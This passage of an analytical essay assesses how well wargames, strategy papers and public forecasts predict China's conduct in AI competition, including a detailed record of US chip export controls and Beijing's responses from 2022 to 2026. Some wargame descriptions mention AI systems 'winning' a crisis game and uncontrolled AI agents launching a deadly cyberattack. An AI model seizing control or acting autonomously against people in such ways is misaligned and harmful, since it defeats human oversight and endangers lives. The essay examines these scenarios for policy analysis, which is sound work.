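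Of the scenarios in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China matters most in the one that was run six times. The players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have achieved it first and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

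Smith and colleagues' own scenario begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that Washington would have to act before Beijing could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. In the second turn, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack.

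These exercises are better evidence about Washington than about Beijing. Of the 50 players in the four runs of the cyberattack scenario, 17 were current or former American officials, and some played roles they had held in government. A Chinese analyst trying to emulate the American leadership could learn a lot from these runs. An equally informative exercise about Beijing would need players who had worked in the Chinese leadership's offices.

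RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenario was the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project runs a crisis game based on *AI 2027*, its forecast in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, including an American president, a chief of staff and one person representing everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. Players decide what their characters do, but they can't change how fast AI improves, because the game follows the forecast's timetable. A dice roll determines the AI's starting values.

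In a variant called "Optimal China", the organisers told the Chinese side to be competent, to fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and to regard American dominance as unacceptable. The AI systems won easily. In an earlier variant, the American government was alarmed and competent instead. It led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily.

One participant explained the difference by leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries, so China accepted its terms. China had little to offer an American government that didn't share its fears. This point is useful for drafting a treaty and doesn't depend on knowing Xi's personality. But it rests on one game of each kind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. The game also started only about nine months before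 superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which gave China little time.

The organisers decided in advance that Beijing would be alarmed about AI. Their game can therefore suggest what an alarmed Beijing might achieve, but it is not evidence that Beijing is or will be alarmed.

The umpire has a lot of discretion here too. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played both the AI Futures game, which lasted more than six hours, and a similar game that lasted an hour and a half. The commenter thought the two were about equally informative. In both, the commenter wanted to be able to trust the responses to players' creative strategies, but the game master only had time for quick rulings.

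### Congress against a machine

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the developers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side. These rules resemble those of Colonel Blotto, the game in which humans beat language models. Over three moves, Red Kraken concentrated first on West Coast ports and then on software that the Americans had left exposed.

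CSIS offers weak evidence for its conclusion that the game "demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". It notes that the attacks resembled real Chinese operations, but the developers had trained the agent on such operations. Going after undefended targets isn't particularly Chinese either. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of ten targets, an attacker from any country who can see this can win five targets by putting six tokens on each.

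CSIS also treats a speech that Xi gave that month as a declaration that China intends to "dominate the United States in the AI race". But CSIS describes Xi as casting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, which is compatible with wanting to dominate the United States but is a different aim. Team B made a similar leap when it inferred Soviet plans from Soviet doctrine.

### Would Beijing sabotage an American project?

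The best-known prediction about rival behaviour in an AI race came from an essay rather than a game. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction.

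The argument is that if Washington starts a project to build superintelligence, Beijing will see a threat to China's survival whether or not the Americans keep control of it. Even if they do, China will face a rival with vastly more powerful AI. China therefore can't risk waiting and will disable the project before either happens. Washington can work this out as well, so it should decide not to start.

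*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several actions that would be open to Beijing: cyberattacks, tampering with the AI model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

This reasoning is about states in general, and it applies to Beijing only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. Suppose they put the loss from American dominance at 100 units, think sabotage would halve the chance of it, and expect American retaliation to do 10 units of harm. If they see a 40 per cent chance that the American project will bring dominance, sabotage reduces their expected loss by 20 units, which is more than the harm from retaliation. At 10 per cent, the reduction is only 5 units, and they should hold back. The break-even point is 20 per cent. A Chinese leader who regards superintelligence as Californian hype would put the chance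 well below that. An American who assumes that Xi shares Silicon Valley's expectations is mirror-imaging.

RAND's $200 billion scenario comes close to testing the argument with the sides reversed, since American players had to respond to a Chinese bid for AGI. Some wanted to counter it, but those most concerned about safety leaned towards an understanding with Beijing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, treats the danger of losing control as a reason for sabotage. Chinese leaders could also draw either conclusion from a fear of losing control.

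*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites many cases of countries sabotaging rivals' military technology, but these alone can't show how likely sabotage is, because a base rate must also include the times when countries held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before its first test in 1949, or China's before its first test in 1964, though American officials discussed striking China's. Both cases resemble an AI race between great powers more closely than an attack on a much weaker country would.

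*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also objects that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. If Beijing can't see an American project clearly, it may act too late or attack a harmless one. The KGB's search for signs of an American first strike shows how easily officers find warnings when they are rewarded for finding them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence. It argues that the threat of sabotage would slow both countries down, whereas racing speeds them up. But it also warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. If cyberattacks also stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipates this by treating physical attacks as a last resort. This addresses the fear that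 a crisis would begin with missiles, but not the case in which all the milder methods have failed.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a darker result with game theory. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. These invented payoffs show how it works, with the American payoff first:

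| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Washington cooperates, Beijing scores 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If Washington sabotages, Beijing scores 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Beijing therefore does better by sabotaging in either case, and the same holds for Washington, so both sabotage and score 1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain both sides, but in this game both carry it out.

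The result depends on the payoffs. If lost trade and retaliation reduced the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 2, Beijing would prefer to cooperate as long as it expected Washington to. The forecast would then depend on how much Beijing trusts Washington, which the model can't measure. RAND's paper adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse.

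Other RAND researchers are less willing to rely on threats. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr accepts that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared being overtaken, but recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want Washington to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a correct forecast of what Beijing will do.

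The sabotage argument is also hard to test. If no project is sabotaged next year, the argument's supporters can say that deterrence worked, or that nobody came close enough to superintelligence. If a data centre fails mysteriously, they can suspect Beijing. A testable forecast would have to specify which American action Beijing would not tolerate, how Beijing would respond, the deadline for that response and its probability.

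### What repeated play can and can't show

Organisers use wargames either to teach or to answer a question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* divides games that answer a question into those that explore a new problem and, increasingly, those designed for repeated play. The AI exercises are mostly useful for exploring a new problem.

These exercises can reveal consequences that nobody had planned for. In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. Taiwan then mattered even more, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. An analyst who asks only whether Beijing would attack data centres could easily miss this effect.

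These exercises also expose conflicts between roles. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in Europe in which governments had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

The exercises also show which assumptions matter most. The players in RAND's cyberattack scenario changed their advice completely depending on whom they blamed, so several suggested investing in faster ways to trace an attack. They also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defences for critical infrastructure.

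A government cannot learn from these exercises how often the real Beijing would retaliate, negotiate or attack. The organisers decide that a crisis has begun, so the number of crises in their games is not evidence of how likely a real one is. Many players take part because they already work on AI or worry about it, whereas a Politburo member may do neither. Green's role-players had accurate briefings on conflicts that had already happened, but nobody can yet write an accurate briefing on a crisis over superintelligence.

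None of these exercises has published a dated forecast of Beijing's behaviour that can now be scored. Girven writes that the aim of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND set its fictional cyberattack, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles, in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened, but this isn't a failed prediction because RAND never said it would. The AI Futures game takes its timetable from a technology forecast whose deadline is the end of 2027, and the players' choices can't confirm that forecast.

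Organisers could fix this easily by asking every player, before and after each game, for the probability that Beijing will take certain steps within a year, such as restoring its minerals ban or announcing a national AGI programme. If the later forecasts had better Brier scores, the players would have learned something true about Beijing. They would have absorbed the game's assumptions if their forecasts became more alarming and scored worse. The organisers would need dozens of different questions, because a hundred players' forecasts about one minerals ban would all be scored against a single Chinese decision.

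## China's answers to American chip controls, 2022-2026

Officials and analysts debating American controls on AI chips have publicly made dated forecasts of Beijing's behaviour, which the wargames did not produce. Since 2022 Washington has tightened these controls several times and loosened them twice. Beijing had to decide whether to retaliate after each tightening and whether to let Chinese companies buy the chips after each loosening. Most of these decisions became public within months, so they are the best available test of how well anyone can predict a rival's response to AI policy.

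### What the controls restrict

Exporters need an American licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, many of the machines that make them, and some related software and memory. Developers train large AI models on thousands of such chips at once, so a country without them has trouble keeping up. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces the policy partly to concern that AI chips could help malicious actors and strengthen the military and computing power of American adversaries. Washington has been trying to strengthen its controls on advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to Sutter's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The broad limits on AI chips began on 7 October 2022.

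At first these limits covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought those chips under the rule. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The H200, which Washington later agreed to let Nvidia sell to China, is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

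### Four years of moves and answers

These are the main American moves and what Beijing did next:

| Date | American move | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December; barred the memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure in May 2023; announced export licences for gallium and germanium in July 2023 |
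| October 2023 | Closed the gap that Nvidia had used | Limited graphite exports three days later; banned exports of rare-earth magnet technology in December |
| December 2024 | Added limits on chipmaking tools, software and fast memory | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day; opened an antitrust case against Nvidia a week later |
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs, then halted H20 sales | Required export licences for seven rare earths, in answer to the tariffs |
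| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it |
| September 2025 | Extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies | Announced sweeping rare-earth controls ten days later, then suspended them under a truce |
| December 2025 | Agreed to H200 sales for a 25 per cent fee | Approved the first deliveries only in August 2026 |
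| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres | Threatened countermeasures, then extended its pause on the minerals ban |

A Chinese measure that follows an American one is not always an answer to it. Beijing announced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 before Washington halted H20 sales. Beijing justified the gallium and germanium licences on national security grounds, according to the trade journal AJOT. The Micron ban was officially about cybersecurity, but Time reports that Chinese diplomats privately admitted it was retaliation for the October 2022 controls. Without that admission, an outsider scoring a forecast of retaliation in May 2023 could not have been sure whether the forecast was right.

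The measures also differed in how much they hurt. Micron sold $3.3 billion a year in China, so losing even some of its customers there hurt. The metals ban of December 2024 was less severe than it sounded. Fortune (2024) described Beijing as "lashing back", but three days later it reported that, according to Chinese customs data, China had shipped no gallium or germanium to the United States all year. The licence requirements of 2023 had apparently already stopped the direct trade. The new ban could still do harm, because Beijing also forbade buyers in other countries to pass the metals on to the United States.

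The rare-earth controls of October 2025 were a much bigger step, and Beijing had partly copied them from Washington. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the controls covered subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by companies on a watch list. Officials would review each application involving advanced chips, using technical thresholds almost identical to the American ones. A forecaster could have learned a good deal about the form of Chinese retaliation from the US Commerce Department's rules. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025), China's mineral controls expanded in both scope and strategic aims between 2023 and 2025.

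Trump and Xi suspended much of this at a meeting in South Korea in October 2025. They met again in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. The September summit launched a dialogue on AI but left the technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 9 November Beijing extended the suspension of some of its trade measures by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). A week later Washington issued its rule on overseas data centres.

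Beijing's responses had become faster after it acted against Micron, which took more than seven months. It banned the metals within one day in 2024 and announced its rare-earth controls within ten days in 2025. In November 2026, Beijing extended a concession eight days after the rule came out, though the earlier pattern would have suggested quick retaliation. The earlier cases came before the truce, and by 2026 China could have lost something it wanted to keep by retaliating.

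### Forecasts at six turning points

The six turning points below involve minerals, purchases of American chips and a decision to hold back. In each case, someone made a public forecast before the outcome was clear. The cases are not a random sample, because journalists quote striking forecasts more often than dull ones and the intelligence agencies' estimates are secret. Six other cases could easily give a better or worse record, so the number of forecasts that came true does not show how often such forecasters are right.

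The first case is China's announcement in July 2023 that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. Until that spring China had done little to retaliate, and many observers thought it was holding back to protect its own ambitions in AI and telecoms, according to Tech Wire Asia (2023). This was a reasonable explanation of China's earlier restraint, based on its interests, but a poor basis for predicting what it did next. Analysts at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, called the licences a "warning shot" in a report carried by the broadcaster KTVZ. Some investors expected restrictions on rare earths to follow, and shares in the Australian rare earths producer Lynas rose 1.5 per cent.

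Eurasia Group was right that more restrictions were coming. Beijing limited exports of graphite in October 2023, antimony in 2024 and rare earths in 2025. Eurasia Group had treated the licences as a signal of what Beijing was prepared to do, while those who expected restraint had reasoned from its interests. Those interests had not changed much, but Beijing had found a way to put pressure on the United States without giving up anything its own AI companies needed. Still, the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong, because it had no deadline and the licences could have been a warning shot even if no further restrictions had followed.

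In December 2024, CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* pointed out that a new Chinese control list allowed for export bans on other strategic minerals. Beijing required licences for tungsten and four other metals in February 2025, and for rare earths in April. The forecast rested on Chinese law and needed no theory of Xi's character. It was useful for listing possible responses, but CSIS gave no odds or timeframe.

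Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was far more definite and far less accurate in April 2025. Four days after Beijing announced its rare-earth licences, he told CNBC that China was playing with "a pair of twos" because it sold America about five times as much as it bought. Within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and in May both governments cut their tariffs. Bessent had also reasoned from China's interests, but he measured them by the value of trade, which doesn't reflect that a car factory can be stopped by the lack of a magnet worth a few dollars that only China makes.

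The clearest failure to predict China's response came after the July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales again. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* dates the reversal to three months after the halt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This policy made sense only if Beijing let the developers buy. Instead, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October.

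Lutnick was probably right about the developers, who wanted the chips, but he mistook their interests for China's. The Financial Times reported that August that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that this had contributed to the campaign against the H20. If so, announcing his forecast helped make it wrong. An analyst emulating Xi might have seen the problem, because a leader who had promoted technological self-reliance for years was unlikely to welcome a foreign official's plan to make his country dependent.

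Washington then offered the much stronger H200. Announcing the decision on 8 December 2025, President Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively". Thompson's evidence in 1962 also came from direct contact with a rival leader, but Xi's response turned out to be a poor guide to what China would do. Xi had good reason to be polite about an offer he could later decline without saying so, whereas Khrushchev had needed the Americans to understand his terms.

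In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to review export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in February that the policy "meaningfully expands China's planning horizon", but warned that the timing of shipments was uncertain, partly because Nvidia would need to reserve manufacturing capacity. On 24 February an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold China a single H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official called exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

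Whether Beijing would approve the purchases mattered more than supply. Suppose an analyst sees a 90 per cent chance that Washington licenses a sale and a 90 per cent chance that a Chinese company wants the chips. An analyst who ignores Beijing would put the chance of a sale at 81 per cent. If Beijing approves only 30 per cent of such purchases, the chance falls to 24 per cent. After the H20 affair, analysts should have included Beijing's approval in their forecasts, and at least one official did. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said within days of Trump's announcement that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. He was drawing on early reports of Beijing's reluctance as well as on Chinese industrial policy, so his statement was only partly a forecast, but it held up well.

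Beijing's refusal only partly explains the low sales. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, blames continued scrutiny in both Beijing and Washington. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling the chips to China although it still had Washington's approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). We therefore can't know how many more H200s Beijing would have let in.

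The last turning point is the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. On the day it came out, Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, asked whether Beijing would retaliate and suggested that rare earths "may come into view", but made no forecast. A few days later Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Chinese regarded the American restrictions as a natural part of the relationship, and predicted that the next Trump-Xi meeting would be about "stability and stability". On 24 November Beijing extended its minerals pause.

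Shen relied on experience of how the leadership thinks, and the extension fits his account, though it is still early. According to the same AsiaOne report, the two leaders were generally expected to extend the wider trade truce when they met at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so that forecast is still unresolved. It is also unclear whether Beijing will carry out its own threat. Its Commerce Ministry had promised countermeasures "if the US persists", and the rule took effect on 19 November.

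Beijing can also retaliate without announcing it. In November 2026, a year into the truce, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. Shen explained that the Chinese had learned to carry out their promises step by step, which leaves them something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. A forecaster who counts only formal bans would score the autumn of 2026 as restraint, and might miss the effect of delayed shipments on American factories.

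### Ministries, companies and Xi

Chinese agencies have different powers, which shape how China responds to chip controls. The Commerce Ministry controls mineral exports. The internet regulator reviewed Micron's chips and summoned Nvidia over the H20. The competition authority handles antitrust cases and must approve large mergers, including some between foreign companies. In August 2023 Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese approval had not arrived. An analyst who uses a single player to represent China would probably think of export bans but overlook the power to hold up a merger.

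Chinese agencies also differ in their public responses. On 17 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry called the new American rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry was more specific, threatening countermeasures while asking for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Two days later Xi met Trump, and Beijing's official account did not mention chip controls. That omission predicted China's behaviour over the next week better than either ministry's statement. This is only one case, but ministries have to object to every American restriction, so their objections reveal little about what China will do.

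Chinese technology companies and the Chinese state want different things. The companies compete with American laboratories and with one another, so they want Nvidia's chips, which are better than the domestic ones. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. If Alibaba and ByteDance could buy all the H200s they wanted, Chinese chipmakers would lose their best customers.

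Beijing's decision in August 2026 looks like a compromise between these interests. Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. The companies would get computing power, and Chinese chipmakers would keep most of the home market.

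This compromise pushed Chinese firms towards data centres abroad, which Washington restricted three months later. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as Stanciuc explains. The new rule also requires licences for chips sent to five countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. Whoever advised Beijing in August may, like Lutnick, have wrongly assumed that the other government would leave a convenient arrangement alone.

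### What Beijing chose and what the controls achieved

How Beijing would react to chip controls is a separate question from whether Chinese laboratories would succeed, though people who argue about the controls often use that success as evidence that somebody predicted the reaction correctly. Beijing decided to subsidise domestic chips, restrict minerals and discourage purchases from Nvidia. Whether Chinese engineers could then make good chips, or train good models without them, depended on physics, money and smuggling as well as policy.

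The usual example is DeepSeek, a private Chinese company that alarmed Washington in January 2025 by releasing a model nearly as good as the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800s, one of the two slowed-down chips that Nvidia sold to China before October 2023. Its success was therefore evidence of a gap in the first rule and of its engineers' skill, although critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. We can learn hardly anything from it about what Xi had decided.

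The effects are also hard to measure. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, a more advanced Nvidia type that America bans from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese models are weaker evidence of the quality of Chinese chips than they seem.

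But effects influence later decisions. James thinks the H200s came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. As those chips improve, Beijing loses less by refusing American ones. To predict the refusals of 2025 and 2026, a forecaster in 2022 would have needed to predict both that China would support its own chipmakers and how well those chipmakers would do.

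### Are China's leaders racing to superhuman AI?

The case for an all-out American effort and the argument that Beijing would sabotage one both depend on what Chinese leaders want from AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. One of its members said China was racing towards the same goal. Other analysts think Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through its economy and does not see AI as a race with a finish line.

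Chinese plans support both readings. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, and the statement set no target or deadline. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

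Xi's speeches are closer to the second reading. He told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. That July he questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. A leader who thought superintelligence would settle the contest with America might still worry about waste in the provinces, but it would be odd for him to mention the waste in public and never superintelligence. Speeches alone can't rule out that he is hiding such a belief. After Team B, it would be rash to assume either that leaders always mean what they say or that a hidden aim must be worse than the stated one.

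Some Chinese company founders are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Their companies compete for engineers and investors who like to hear this. These statements are good evidence that Chinese laboratories are racing each other, but weaker evidence about the Politburo, which later told some of these companies not to buy the chips they wanted.

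The spending figures are large but ambiguous. In 2024 Beijing created a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, and early in 2025 an AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing. Four American companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on data centres. The gap could mean that China isn't racing, or that it wants to race but can't buy enough chips, which is what the controls are meant to achieve. Most of Beijing's own money went into making chips, which a government would fund whether it wanted superintelligence in 2035 or just a chip industry that Washington couldn't cut off.

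American officials have made the vocabulary more confusing. The White House said that Trump and Xi agreed at the September 2026 summit to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. When BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced the November rule, it used "super intelligence chips" for what everyone had previously called AI chips. A Chinese official who uses the new term in later documents may therefore just mean AI, though somebody searching those documents for signs of a race might read it as a shared ambition.

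Beijing's refusal of American chips is probably the best evidence of what it expected from AI, because it meant giving up computing power. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, should have wanted every H200 it could get. Beijing instead accepted less computing power in the short term for a stronger chip industry later, which suggests that it was planning for a long contest. MacEachin's office tested Gorbachev's words in a similar way in 1986, by asking what he would have to give up if he meant them.

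China's refusal of most H200s should change an analyst's mind by an amount that depends on how the analyst describes the decision. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 per cent belief that the leadership is racing to superintelligence, and thinks a racing leadership would have a 30 per cent chance of turning away most H200s and a non-racing one a 70 per cent chance. Learning of the refusal should lower the belief to about 22 per cent. But the analyst could instead describe the same policy as keeping Nvidia's chips out of the mainland while letting companies use plenty of them abroad. If a racing leadership would have perhaps a 60 per cent chance of doing that, and a non-racing one still 70 per cent, the belief falls only to 36 per cent. Much of the disagreement may come from this choice of description, since both sides accept the facts about purchases.

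### Better evidence, familiar mistakes

Analysts estimating China's aims know much more than the missile-gap forecasters did. Chinese companies publish many of their models and technical papers, and reporters often find out within weeks what regulators have told the companies not to buy. An analyst who claims that Beijing is racing as fast as it can has to explain the H200 decision, whereas the Air Force in 1958 could interpret a pause in Soviet missile tests almost as it liked.

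Even so, some of the reasoning resembles Team B's. Treating the 2017 plan, a published ambition, as proof of a secret drive for dominance repeats Team B's step from doctrine to intention. That step is weaker still when the analyst's conclusion is about superintelligence, because the plan's stated ambition is to lead in innovation. Analysts who explain the lack of a visible Chinese crash programme by saying it must be well hidden are reasoning as Team B did about Soviet submarine detectors.

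Both sides of this dispute risk mirror-imaging. Americans who expect superintelligence soon may assume that Chinese leaders do too. Sceptics who assume that Beijing will be content with useful applications may be substituting their own judgement of how much is enough for Beijing's. American estimators did this in the 1960s, when they thought Moscow would stop at "a satisfactory deterrent", and their estimates were far too low.

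The evidence could also go out of date quickly. Most of the speeches and plans that suggest a focus on applications date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced much since. Xi could change his mind as suddenly as Gorbachev did about his army, and analysts who relied on old speeches would notice late. They could watch for decisions that only a racing government would be likely to make, such as letting a few laboratories import unlimited Nvidia chips even though this would hurt domestic chipmakers, or taking chips from private companies for one national project. Beijing had done neither by the time Nvidia withdrew from the market, and the first test now depends on Nvidia being willing to sell.
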